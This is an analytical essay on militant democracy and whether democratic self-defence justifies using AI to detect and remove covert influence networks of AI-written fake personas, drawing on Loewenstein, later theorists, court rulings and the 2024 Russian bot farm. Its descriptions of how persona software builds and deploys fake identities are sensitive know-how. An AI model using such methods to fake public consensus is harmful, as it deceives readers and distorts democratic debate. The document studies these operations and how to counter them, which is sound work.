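# Militant democracy and the use of AI to detect and suppress covert influence by fake personas

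## What is militant democracy, and what are coordinated synthetic personas?

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict political rights in advance to stop people from using those rights to abolish democracy. Jurists developed it in the 1930s, as one European democracy after another gave way to dictatorship, and the founders of West Germany wrote it into their constitution in 1949. It is the repressive form of democratic self-defence, which also includes measures that restrict no one's rights, such as civic education.

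Militant democracy was conceived with political parties and their members in mind. In recent years, governments and private groups have begun to campaign through social media accounts in the names of people who do not exist, with AI writing most of the posts. States, platforms and AI companies now look for these accounts, partly with AI of their own. When they shut one down, they decide who may take part in a political argument, on the grounds that the argument needs protecting. Theorists of militant democracy have debated that kind of justification for ninety years.

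### Loewenstein's argument

The classic statement of militant democracy comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States after Hitler took power. Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, argued that no common cause explained the growth of fascist movements. They had grown in countries with and without thwarted national ambitions, in places with a long habit of self-government, and in places where the depression had caused little acute misery. That left two possibilities. Fascism might be one of the great movements of the spirit, like the liberalism that had swept away absolutism, in which case resisting it was a waste of effort. Or it might be "only a technique for gaining and holding power", which democracies could study and block.

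Loewenstein took the second view. Mussolini had marched on Rome before he had a programme, and Franco seemed to need none, but fascists did have a method. They constantly repeated simple claims, directed general discontent at chosen targets such as Jews and bankers, set sections of the public against each other, and hid the calculation behind these tactics. The method depended on democratic conditions, and Loewenstein called the mechanism of democracy a Trojan horse. Fascists carefully stayed within the law while using free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to discredit the institutions that granted them. Democrats who believed in equal treatment for all opinions could not bring themselves to exclude a party that rejected democratic rules.

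Loewenstein needed the word "technique" to answer the objection that ideas survive bans. Germany outlawed socialism from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back. He accepted this about ideas but denied that it applied to fascism, which he thought had none. That denial is shaky, because a few paragraphs earlier he had listed ideological elements that fascists shared across borders, including antisemitism, hatred of Marxism and the leadership principle.

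He then argued by analogy with war. Democracies had suspended constitutional guarantees between 1914 and 1918, and few people seriously objected. Fascism had now declared war on democracy from within, he said, so governments should try to save it "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He meant the suspension to be temporary but set no test for when it should end.

The danger he described also operated in public. Earlier revolutionaries had conspired in secret, and most states had laws against secret societies. He thought fascism needed publicity and could never have grown without it. That difference matters for any attempt to apply his argument to operators who hide.

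Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorted the anti-fascist laws of eleven European democracies into fourteen groups. Several dealt with force or the threat of it: rebellion, private militias, political uniforms, firearms, and subversion in the army. Others went further into ordinary politics by dissolving parties and stripping their deputies of seats, punishing false rumours and insults to democratic institutions, barring officials from belonging to extremist parties, setting up political police, and restricting propaganda from abroad. Loewenstein saw no remedy for foreign radio or for secret foreign money that reached a movement through private individuals.

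Karl Loewenstein admired Czechoslovakia most. A statute of October 1933 let its government dissolve any party whose activity it judged likely to endanger the republic. Membership alone counted as evidence of guilt, and members lost their seats and their eligibility for office. An administrative court made the final decision on a dissolution. Even so, Konrad Henlein regrouped the German nationalists in a formally law-abiding party, which won 44 seats in 1935, one fewer than the largest governing party.

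Other cases in the catalogue support its conclusion less well. Finland did use the laws that had crushed its Communists against a semi-fascist movement soon afterwards, and remained a working democracy. But in Austria Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of all kinds in 1933, and within a year he had destroyed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. In Estonia President Konstantin Päts ruled with nearly unlimited powers and a single party, but Loewenstein counted the country as a success because he took the suspension of constitutional government to be transitional. Päts still allowed no free competition between parties when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. Loewenstein ended by asking for a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy, in which liberal-minded men would apply authority for liberal ends. He wanted them to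 stay answerable to the people through constitutional processes, but said little about who would hold them to it.

### The paradox and the instruments

A democracy that extends every freedom to its enemies may lose those freedoms if the enemies win, but withholding them already gives up part of what the democracy meant to defend.

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) wrote, "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance." People who quote that line often leave out the condition that follows it. Popper thought suppression "most unwise" as long as argument and public opinion could keep the intolerant in check. He claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, when they refused argument and answered it with fists or pistols.

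The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen took the opposite view and kept it after watching the Weimar Republic fall. In *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) trace his position first to relativism, the belief that nobody can show a political value to be absolutely right. It follows that everyone's political will deserves equal weight, and that only a majority can decide the law. Kelsen wrote in 1932 that a democracy which asserts itself against the majority's will has ceased to be one. He did allow the state to forbid force, which meant distinguishing between spreading an idea and preparing a coup. He admitted that this line is hard to draw and said that democracy has to live with the danger.

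Postwar states that followed Loewenstein more than Kelsen have four main instruments. The best known is the party ban, which in Germany only the Federal Constitutional Court can order. The court can also impose a milder sanction. In January 2024, as Baume and Ragazzoni note, it denied public funds and tax breaks to Die Heimat, the far-right party formerly called the NPD. The second instrument, forfeiture of rights, applies to individuals. Under Article 18 of the German constitution, a person who abuses free expression, assembly or certain other rights to fight the democratic order can lose them, though again only the Constitutional Court can order this. Third, abuse-of-rights clauses, such as Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, prevent people from invoking a right to destroy the rights of others. Fourth, loyalty screening keeps opponents of the constitution out of public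 service; the Czechoslovak law of 1933 already covered schoolteachers and state pensioners.

Each of these assumes there is someone to act against, either a party with a register of members or a person who can answer in court.

### Networks of invented people

A synthetic persona is an account with an invented identity that poses as a real person and uses AI to write most of its posts. A persona network is a set of such accounts that appear independent, although one operator directs them towards a shared goal. The operator is usually running a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Platforms have an older and broader term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are, whether or not they use AI.

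Persona networks differ a great deal in how much they can do without people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, describe the far end of the range, which they call a malicious AI swarm. Its agents

1. keep persistent identities and memories;
2. coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
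3. adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies;
4. work with minimal human oversight;
5. can operate across several platforms.

Any persona network has the second feature to some degree. It also has at least a little of the first, because an invented person has to stay consistent from week to week. The other three features show how far the operator has moved from a tool that staff run by hand towards a system that runs itself.

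Older bots had almost none of this. Their operators scheduled posts by hand or by rigid script and got attention by posting the same slogan from hundreds of accounts, often enough for ranking algorithms to promote it. The repetition also made the bots easier to detect, because detection generally relies on finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A language model can word the same message in many ways, use local slang and post at irregular hours, and Schroeder and colleagues expect this variety to get past detectors that caught "copy-paste" bots.

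The variety also makes the personas' agreement look independent, which is the main reason to treat these networks as a problem for democracy and not just as spam. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think. If fifty strangers in different online communities express the same view in their own words, a reader has some reason to take it seriously, provided they reached it separately. A persona network fakes this independence to create synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people agree, even if no single post is false.

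It is still unclear how close real operators have come to running a swarm. In September, The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, relayed a New York Times investigation, which reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots. A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, and expected mixed teams of people and machines to come first. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reserve the word "swarm" for systems that both learn from replies and divide the work among their agents, and software can open accounts and post by itself without doing either. DiResta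 (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether any of these campaigns changes minds.

### The Russian bot farm of 2024

One well-documented case illustrates most features of coordinated synthetic personas. On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X, all belonging to what it called an AI-enhanced bot farm.

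Several people in Russia operated the bot farm. A deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT led the development of its software from 2022, because RT's leadership wanted ways to reach audiences beyond television. Early in 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and funding. RT employees joined the organisation, and its members had access to the bot farm.

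The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with American, Dutch and Canadian partners, explains how software called Meliorator produced fake personas. An operator chose an archetype, and the program filled in a location, a political leaning and a life story. Some personas had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others were nearly blank and were used to "like" existing posts. A third kind built up activity and followers until it looked genuine, then repeated the messages of the rest. The personas often claimed to be American. One, supposedly a resident of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin talking about territories in Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania. Another posed as a constituent and replied to a candidate for federal office with a video in which Putin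 justified the war in Ukraine.

By the five features, this was a persona network that fell well short of a swarm. Its identities persisted, and its accounts repeated one another's points in wording suited to each archetype. But operators set the actions from a control panel, and the software worked only on X, although its code mentioned Facebook and Instagram. The personas could answer direct messages but generally avoided doing so because it would have required responding in real time.

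The US government targeted the infrastructure behind the personas. The operators had used the two domains to run private email servers, and needed those email addresses to register accounts on X. According to CyberScoop, warrants from a federal court in Arizona ordered the domain registrar to redirect both domains to servers under FBI control. The Justice Department relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions statute, and on money-laundering law, so the legal basis did not depend on what the personas said. Its officials were less careful to keep speech out of their public comments. Gary Restaino, the US Attorney for Arizona, welcomed a robust exchange of ideas and added that "those ideas should be generated by Americans, for Americans". No court had to rule on that principle.

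X had already found and suspended many of the accounts. It voluntarily suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service.

### What a defender can do, and who the defenders are

"Suppressing" a persona network can mean any of six things, and they differ in whom they touch.

| Step | What the defender does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Scans accounts, posts or requests to an AI model for signs of coordination | Platform, AI company, state |
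| Attribute | Names the operator behind the accounts | State, platform, AI company |
| Label | Tells readers that an account or post is probably part of a network | Platform |
| Demote | Shows the posts to fewer people | Platform |
| Remove | Suspends the accounts, or cuts the operator off from the AI model | Platform, AI company |
| Prosecute | Brings charges, or seizes property through a court | State |

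Monitoring affects each account the least but covers the most accounts, since a detector has to examine everyone to find the few fake personas. Schroeder and colleagues want it to run continuously, with public audits. For labels, they propose optional "AI shields", which would mark posts likely to come from a swarm and let each user decide whether to hide them. Removal silences an account, which may belong to a real person if the defender has made a mistake. Prosecution requires the most proof and is often not possible because the operator lives abroad. The July 2024 announcement included seizures and searches but no charges against named individuals.

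No AI company took part in that announcement, but by 2026 AI companies were acting on their own initiative. In October, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted one Russian and one Iranian operation, which had used invented journalists and a sham think tank. Platforms also continued to act. In August, X identified some 200,000 accounts, of which about 200 had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

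The three defenders have access to different information. An AI company can see what an operator asks its model to write, but not always where the text is posted. A platform can see the accounts and their behavior, but often has to guess who runs them. A state can compel records from both and add its own intelligence. The defenders also follow different rules. The FBI needed a judge's warrant to seize two domain names, while X needed only its terms of service to suspend the accounts.

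## Does the theory of democratic self-defence extend to covert influence?

A government that bans a party can cite the party's programme as evidence of anti-democratic aims, but a persona network publishes no programme, and its posts may contain nothing anti-democratic. The 200 or so accounts from the Chinese bot farm that posted against AI data centres, for example, took a position that many real citizens hold and that any legislature could adopt.

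Militant democracy in its strict form gives a state no reason to act against those accounts. An operator who wants to slow the building of data centres, or to make Americans quarrel about them, need not want to abolish democracy. If a democracy may still act, the operator must have committed some other wrong, and which accounts the democracy may act against depends on what that wrong is.

### What wrong does a persona network commit?

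One candidate is deception about who is speaking. Readers use a speaker's identity to judge what the speaker knows and stands to gain. The operators of the Russian bot farm of 2024 presumably invented a resident of Minneapolis because an employee of RT would have convinced fewer people. But democracies have good reasons to protect speakers who hide their names. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the American constitution as "Publius", and people who criticise an employer or a violent government may have no other safe way to speak. Hiding a name is also hard to separate in practice from inventing an identity. Hamilton, Madison and Jay used a pen name without claiming a false background, but a dissident who gives a false home town for safety has invented part of an identity.

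Another candidate is synthetic consensus, which gives readers false evidence of what the public thinks. The wrong is the same wherever the operator lives. Such evidence may affect how people act. *Applying Militant Democracy to Defend Against Social Media Harms* (Netanel, 2023) cites historical research suggesting that, in German regions with a long history of antisemitism, people took Nazi propaganda as a cue that the regime was on their side and that they could now act on prejudices they already held. The regime did support them, but a persona network can give people the same cue when almost nobody is on their side.

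Campaigns have always exaggerated their support, by hiring crowds or by sending supporters letters to sign, and the law tolerates much of this. That makes it difficult to explain why fifty invented people are worse than fifty paid ones. The best answer is that invented people are cheaper to add and harder to expose. A campaign has to find and pay each person in a hired crowd, and any of them can tell a reporter about it. An operator can add another thousand personas for very little money, without hiring anyone to pose as a supporter who could later reveal the scheme.

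The remaining candidate is foreign control over self-government. Unlike citizens, a foreign government does not live under the laws it argues about, and voters cannot remove it if its advice turns out badly. Gary Restaino, the US Attorney in the bot farm case, put this view bluntly when he said that Americans should generate the ideas in their own debates. Taken literally, that principle would rule out a foreign newspaper's signed editorial about an American election, but not an American firm's use of the same fake personas for an American client.

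Five cases show how differently the three answers work.

| Case | Deceives readers about the speaker | Fakes the number of supporters | Comes from a foreign power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dissident posts under a false name | Yes | No | No |
| Union members all post the same script | No | No | No |
| A foreign state broadcaster posts under its own name | No | No | Yes |
| A domestic firm runs 500 personas for a client | Yes | Yes | No |
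| The Russian bot farm of 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two persona networks differ from the other speakers only in faking support, so faked support is the best reason for acting against a network as such. Foreign control still affects what rights the operator can claim and which remedies are available, but it is not enough to justify action by itself.

### The case for extending the doctrine

Neil Netanel, a law professor at UCLA, argues for applying militant democracy to social media, but he concedes at the outset that many people who spread disinformation do not oppose democracy. Some are populists attacking an established elite, and others are opportunists who want to win elections. Those who use bots and fake accounts have motives ranging from politics to money.

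Netanel answers with a broad reading of the doctrine, under which a democracy must protect the integrity of public debate and the equal standing of citizens within it, as well as stop its declared enemies. European states already restrict some speech for these reasons. They prohibit hate speech partly because it drives its targets out of public life, whether or not the speaker plans to seize power. Many also limit paid political advertising on radio and television so that rich groups cannot dominate the most powerful media. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a ban on such advertising. Netanel adds that democracies may regulate before their survival is in immediate danger, provided that the regulation is narrow and addresses a serious, palpable harm.

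The advertising rules fit persona networks much better than party bans do, because they apply regardless of what the advertiser believes about democracy. They address the worry that one participant can pay to be heard far more than the rest, and a persona network gives its operator the same advantage secretly and for less money. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse, including those from "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services, whatever the user's aims.

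Even so, a rule against buying influence can restrict groups it wasn't aimed at. In a Swiss case that Netanel also cites, the same court found that an advertising ban had violated the free expression of an association against factory farming, which was not the kind of wealthy interest that such bans are meant to restrain.

Netanel's reading is broad enough to count generous funding for public broadcasters among the ways in which militant democracies defend themselves. If that is militant democracy, the term no longer identifies what made the doctrine controversial, which is that the state takes rights from people because of what they might do with them. Funding a broadcaster takes away nobody's rights, but closing a platform account may, and the broadcaster's good reputation does not justify the closure. Others have stretched the term too. I-CONnect's *The State of Militant Democracy* gives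 as examples a proposal to regulate disinformation in Taiwan on militant-democracy grounds and attempts to draw on party bans when regulating platforms.

In *Militant Democracy Comes to the Metaverse?* (2023), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq compares social media platforms to political parties. Parties are private bodies that democracy cannot do without, and postwar Europe had to decide what to do when one threatened democracy itself. Huq thinks platforms now raise the same problem, because they have become a central part of public debate and may also be damaging it. He finds the older cases useful because Europeans debated them outside the First Amendment, and so raised questions that American free-speech lawyers tend to neglect, but he does not claim that the cases supply a list of remedies.

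Huq's analogy fits platforms but not persona networks, because democracy needs parties and probably places where people can argue, but not invented constituents. If a defender has identified a network correctly, democracy loses nothing of value by closing it, and the old paradox largely disappears. The paradox remains for everything that resembles a network from outside, such as pseudonymous critics, organised letter-writing campaigns, and newcomers who repeat a party's talking points because they agree with them.

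*Democratic Self-Defense* (Haupt, 2025) proposes combining militant democracy with horizontal effect, the constitutional principle that fundamental rights bind private parties as well as the state. Florida and Texas have passed laws that limit platforms' power to remove users or posts, while New York and California have passed laws against hate speech and other abuse on platforms. Haupt treats these as two halves of one approach, each undesirable without the other. Under this approach, a state could press platforms to remove persona networks, and a real person whose account was removed by mistake could assert a right to free speech against the platform. American law currently blocks such a claim because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

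### Narrower theories

Some recent theorists have instead tried to limit militant democracy to defending what a democracy cannot do without. Nitzschner discusses two of them, Alexander Kirshner and Bastiaan Rijpkema, in *Democratising militant democracy?*. Each identifies a minimum that a state may defend and leaves the rest to ordinary politics.

Kirshner begins with a right to participate that democrats and anti-democrats share. According to a discussion of his book at Cato Unbound, he would protect anti-democrats because they too have morally relevant interests at stake in what a democracy decides. In his view, a state may intervene only when someone interferes with other people's participation, and only to restore those people's ability to take part, not to perfect democracy.

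A fake persona has no interests and so no claim to take part, though its operator may have one. If a citizen runs fifty accounts, a platform can close forty-nine of them and leave that citizen with the same voice as everyone else, but a lifetime ban would remove the citizen's voice there entirely. Kjartan Koch Mikalsen's *Democratic Self-Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports a related distinction drawn by the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller. In Müller's view, banning a party that exists to abolish democracy can be compatible with recognising its supporters' claims on the political system, but stripping a person of all political rights comes close to doing what anti-democrats themselves want to do.

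It is harder to show that the fifty accounts interfere with anyone, because they leave other people free to speak and vote. The best argument is that replies from invented constituents, like the one in the Russian bot farm, can mislead a candidate about local opinion, so that real constituents get less attention than they are due. That counts as interference in Kirshner's sense if it happens on a large enough scale. A few stray replies would hardly qualify, and his theory does not also permit a state to suppress ordinary political lies.

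Rijpkema defines democracy as self-correction. The people make a decision, live with the consequences, and change it if they regret it. A decision to abolish democracy destroys the means of reversing it, so a democracy may resist that one choice. At first sight, this argument does not justify resisting most persona networks, because the decisions they target can be reversed. For example, voters who regret blocking a data centre can approve one the following year.

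On a more demanding reading of the theory, self-correction requires voters to know something about how a policy is going and what other people think of it. Suppose a government cuts a benefit and most people are worse off, but networks of fake personas fill every forum with satisfied recipients. Voters who are struggling may conclude that they are the exception, and the mistake may take longer to correct. But people also learn from opinion polls, newspapers, neighbours and election results, and a network would have to overwhelm many of these sources before it threatened self-correction in the fundamental way that Rijpkema requires. His theory therefore supports action against networks that saturate public debate, but offers little support for a platform acting against 200 accounts it has found.

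Nitzschner welcomes these limits but sees a bias towards existing institutions in both theories. A state can only defend institutions that it already has, and once officials treat those institutions as the essence of democracy, any radical change starts to look like an attack. What counts as normal is even less settled in online debate than in parliaments. A defender who treats today's campaigning habits as natural may mistake a new form of mass organisation for manipulation, especially if its members use AI to help them write.

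### Who decides, and on whose behalf?

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, in their 2016 article *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?*, object to naming an enemy. Democracies normally settle disputes by letting everyone concerned take part. But they cannot use this method to decide who may take part, because they would first have to decide whose votes count. Some authority has to decide instead, and its decision is arbitrary from a democratic point of view. Critics call this decisionism and trace it to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who thought politics rested on distinguishing friends from enemies.

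This objection is much weaker against removing fake personas, because doing so excludes nobody from the political community. It still applies in part, because a defender may exclude a real person by mistake and somebody has to choose which networks are worth pursuing.

Netanel replies to critics of this kind that independent courts and agencies can check abuses. He also points out that European democracies with militant features score higher than the United States on the democracy indices of Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem. He admits that the scores may have many explanations. The comparison is also flawed because a country that badly abused its defensive powers would soon drop out of the group of democracies being compared. Courts can review only the cases that reach them, and X suspended the Russian personas under its own terms of service.

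In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, Malkopoulou and Norman (2018) compare militant democracy with a procedural model and a social one, and criticise it for an elitism that shuts people out. Loewenstein's second article of 1937 supports this criticism. He wrote that liberal democracy suited only the "political aristocrats among the nations" and was losing to "the awakened masses".

The procedural model, which is close to Kelsen's position, keeps political competition open to everyone, including opponents of democracy. Malkopoulou and Norman think it avoids exclusion but is detached from social and political realities. The model still provides one good argument against persona networks. Election officials discard forged ballots whichever candidate they favour, even when there are too few to change the result. A fake persona resembles a forged ballot because it lets one person count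 more than once. The resemblance is limited, because nobody adds up posts to decide who governs, and no rule entitles each citizen to the same number of posts.

Malkopoulou and Norman prefer the social model, in which social justice is a precondition of political participation. On Mikalsen's account of the reasoning, rising inequality goes together with falling trust in democratic institutions, so a state that redistributes early may never need militant measures. Some critics find this elitist too, because it treats people's political beliefs as products of their circumstances. Mikalsen answers that everyone is open to non-rational influence, so the model is not condescending to any one group. His answer seems right, but the model does little about synthetic consensus, because a reader with a secure job is no better able to see that fifty commenters share an operator. Mikalsen lists regulating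 digital platforms as a separate task alongside redistribution.

Free-speech critics object to the very idea of protecting citizens from propaganda. Jacob Mchangama, who heads the think tank The Future of Free Speech, holds that such protection damages democracy. The case for this view is strong, because democracies give adults the vote on the assumption that they can weigh what they hear, including propaganda. A government that judges people unfit to read certain messages will have trouble explaining why they are fit to vote. Mikalsen warns that autocratic populists win votes by setting the people against a corrupt elite, and that speech restrictions can strengthen this appeal.

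How much of this applies to persona networks depends on whether the defender suppresses a view or only corrects false evidence about who holds it and how many people share it. One useful check is whether the operator could still post the same message under a true name. If so, the defender has only corrected the evidence, and readers can judge the view better than before. If not, the defender has suppressed the view, and Mchangama's objection applies in full. This is also a reason to prefer labels to removal where a label is enough, since a label corrects the evidence and leaves the argument in place.

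### What Loewenstein said about threats from outside

In *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense*, You-Hao Lai (2026), a legal scholar from Taiwan, thinks theorists have paid too little attention to foreign states. Lai explains that the major works of the past decade address only internal threats because those seemed to raise the hard question of how to justify limits on citizens who use their own rights against democracy. Defence against a violent foreign attack does not raise that question. But foreign manipulation is rarely violent, and it is so mixed with protected speech that countering it also burdens citizens' rights. The foreign government is immune in the courts, and penalties against its local agents do not affect it. Lai concludes that the state has to take the lead.

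Lai presents this as a return to the theory's origins and quotes Loewenstein's remark that the "parrying of subversive activities directed against the state from outside" was a fundamental function of democratic states. The quotation is accurate and comes from the discussion of the last of fourteen groups of laws in Loewenstein's second article. Loewenstein did regard fascism as an international movement with money and headquarters abroad.

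The surrounding passage supports Lai only in part. Most of the measures Loewenstein lists there dealt with openly foreign people and things: speakers at meetings, imported newspapers, visitors who wore fascist symbols, local branches of foreign parties. He had no remedy for secret funding, the covert part. He also never had to ask whether foreign origin was enough reason to act, because the propaganda he described came from fascist governments that wanted to undermine democratic constitutions. A Chinese network that argues against data centres is also foreign, but it does not necessarily have that aim. Lai is right that foreign threats were part of the theory in 1937, but Loewenstein did not argue that a message becomes dangerous to democracy just because a foreigner is secretly behind it.

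### Does targeting behaviour avoid the problem?

Lai's main proposal is to regulate the structure of the information environment and the behaviour of those who manipulate it, while leaving content mostly alone. Privacy law would protect the personal data that operators use to target audiences. Safety standards would make AI systems harder to misuse. Platforms would have to detect and limit coordinated inauthentic behaviour and trace the covert foreign money behind it. Providers controlled by authoritarian states would have heavier duties.

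Rules about behaviour have advantages over judging posts one by one. They can cover a persona network that uses only true statements, which a fact-checker has no reason to flag, and they leave alone a person who posts falsehoods without pretending to be a crowd. Officials need not decide who is right about data centres. Lai also argues that the traditional remedy of more speech fails against a state that floods public debate to exhaust people's attention.

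Lai claims only that these measures ease the conflict with free expression, and accepts that they would still need a clear legal basis, due process, judicial review and proportionality. That caution is justified, because the purpose of the rules can still lead to judgments about content. Lai wants to protect the conditions in which people can produce, circulate and receive reliable information, which requires someone to decide what is reliable. Stopping one operator from posing as many different people is a narrower purpose and easier to defend.

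The narrower purpose still requires definitions of "coordinated" and "inauthentic". Union members who post an agreed script are coordinated in the ordinary sense, and so are party volunteers and the fans of a pop group. "Inauthentic" might describe a pseudonym, a politician whose staff write every post, or a shy person who asks a chatbot to improve a comment. Whoever defines these terms decides which kinds of political organisation count as normal. Groups with little money and no famous spokesperson will often be borderline cases, because they can only show how many supporters they have.

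The arbitrariness objection applies less strongly to a rule against secretly running many accounts as different people than to a rule against subversion, because the first rule leaves much less to official discretion. Whether a party is an enemy of democracy depends on a contested judgment about its aims and about what democracy requires, but whether one operator controls fifty accounts is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on anyone's politics. A court can hear evidence on it, and an accused user can prove the defender wrong. A rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is vaguer and leaves more to official discretion.

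Enforcement also leaves room for discretion. Most anti-extremist laws of the 1930s used neutral language. Loewenstein records that Finland, Latvia and Lithuania did not name communists in their anti-communist statutes, though everyone knew who the targets were. When the Swiss government named the Communist Party in a bill of 1936, the public reacted so badly that parliament changed the text to cover all subversive movements. Legislators usually left "subversive" undefined and let the government decide what it covered, with an appeal to a court in some countries. Neutral wording still had some value, since Finland also used its laws against the semi-fascists, but it could not make a government investigate both sides. Similarly, a platform can apply a neutral definition correctly every time and still favour one side if it searches hard for Russian networks and never examines domestic consultancies.

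Courts will not necessarily correct this. In *Digital Militant Democracy*, Marcia (2026) uses the title term for a phase in which democracies increasingly defend elections against AI-enhanced manipulation, as Romania's Constitutional Court did in 2024 when it annulled the first round of a presidential election. Marcia accepts that constitutional law has to respond but finds that states have not settled when interference is serious enough to justify intervention. It is unclear whether that should depend on how many voters saw the material, how much of it there was, or how close to polling day it appeared, and whether the rules cover encrypted messages and informal networks of supporters. Without settled rules, judges may struggle to tell organic political communication from coordinated manipulation, and someone can later use a precedent meant to protect an election to overturn another. Marcia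 recommends that legislatures set the thresholds in advance and specify who may bring a complaint and which body decides it.

Marcia also warns that a party might circulate a deepfake of itself to provoke a court into intervening. Similarly, anyone can buy fake supporters for a rival and then report them. Correctly identifying a persona network does not establish whether the candidate it promotes was involved, so a rule that penalised candidates for their fake supporters would reward rivals who planted them.

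## How dangerous must fake personas be before a democracy may act?

A democracy needs little proof that a fake account is dangerous before closing it. But searching for fake accounts also subjects many real people to scrutiny, and prosecuting the domestic helpers of a fake-account network, or cancelling a vote it tried to sway, is more drastic. A state that does any of these things should be able to say how much harm the networks could do. Courts have had to decide how much danger justifies acting against political parties and agitators, and their answers differ widely.

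### How much danger courts have required

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set the lowest threshold in 1956, when it banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), which had won 2.2% of the vote at the previous federal election. The court required evidence of an aggressive, combative attitude towards the constitutional order, but held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of succeeding in the foreseeable future.

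The same court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, raised the threshold in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*. The chamber that represents the German states had asked it to ban the far-right NPD. The judges agreed that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working systematically towards one. But they unanimously refused the ban because they found no "specific and weighty indications" that the party might succeed. The NPD had won 1.3% in the 2013 federal election and held no seat in any state parliament.

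Under this test the state has to show only that the party is not entirely unlikely to succeed, not that a concrete danger already exists. Judges look at the party's membership, money, organisation, election results, publications, allies and methods. Violence is in itself a weighty indication. So is an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely, over time, to stop people from taking part in politics freely and equally, even if the party creates it in only one region. Purely subjective feelings of threat do not count.

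The European Court of Human Rights used stricter-sounding words in 2003, when it upheld Turkey's dissolution of Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party. It held that a state need not wait for a party to take power and start dismantling democracy if the danger is already "sufficiently established and imminent". Refah had led a coalition government, so its chances of taking power were not remote. Lawyers disagree about whether every ban has to meet this standard. The Bundesverfassungsgericht thought that not every ban did. It pointed out that the European court had upheld bans on regional parties in Spain for condoning terrorism without considering the parties' size. It also noted that the European court, when ruling against a ban, had sometimes added that the party had no real chance of changing anything. This reading is plausible, but the German court was defending its own test.

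The threshold moved much further in the United States. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted the test of Learned Hand, the appeals judge in the case, who had asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. If *G* is the gravity of the harm, *p* its probability and *L* the loss of free speech, the state may act when *p* × *G* is greater than *L*. This is a problem because *G* can be enormous. If a judge thinks the end of constitutional government is a million times worse than jailing eleven people for their opinions, any probability above one in a million is enough to justify jailing them.

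*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) removed that trade-off. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Under this test, the severity of a harm cannot make up for its being unlikely or far off.

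None of these tests fits persona networks as it stands. A network that neither opposes democracy nor calls for crime would not meet even the KPD test. The tests can apply to persona networks only if they require a lesser harm than the end of democracy. That harm could be damage to every citizen's equal chance to take part in forming the political will, which the judges in the NPD case counted among the principles a free state cannot do without. The evidence then has to show that fake personas can seriously distort that process.

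### What known operations have achieved

The best-studied operation predates generative AI. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers given by about 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign with the agency's posts those users could have seen. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the most exposed were mainly strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The sample was too small to detect a shift of a few thousand votes, but the finding makes a large effect on Twitter users unlikely. Schroeder and colleagues accept the finding but add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that relying on human staff limited how much it could produce and test.

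Six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections did no better. Twitter had linked three to China and three to Iran, and it gave their posts to outside researchers. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls that her team at Stanford and its partners found that the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. These figures do not measure how many people saw the posts, since people can read a tweet without liking it. Some of the likes may also have come from other fake accounts rather than real readers.

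Two operations that OpenAI disrupted in October 2026 went further. The company rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several platforms, or breaks out of its first community on one.
3. It breaks out on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
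5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
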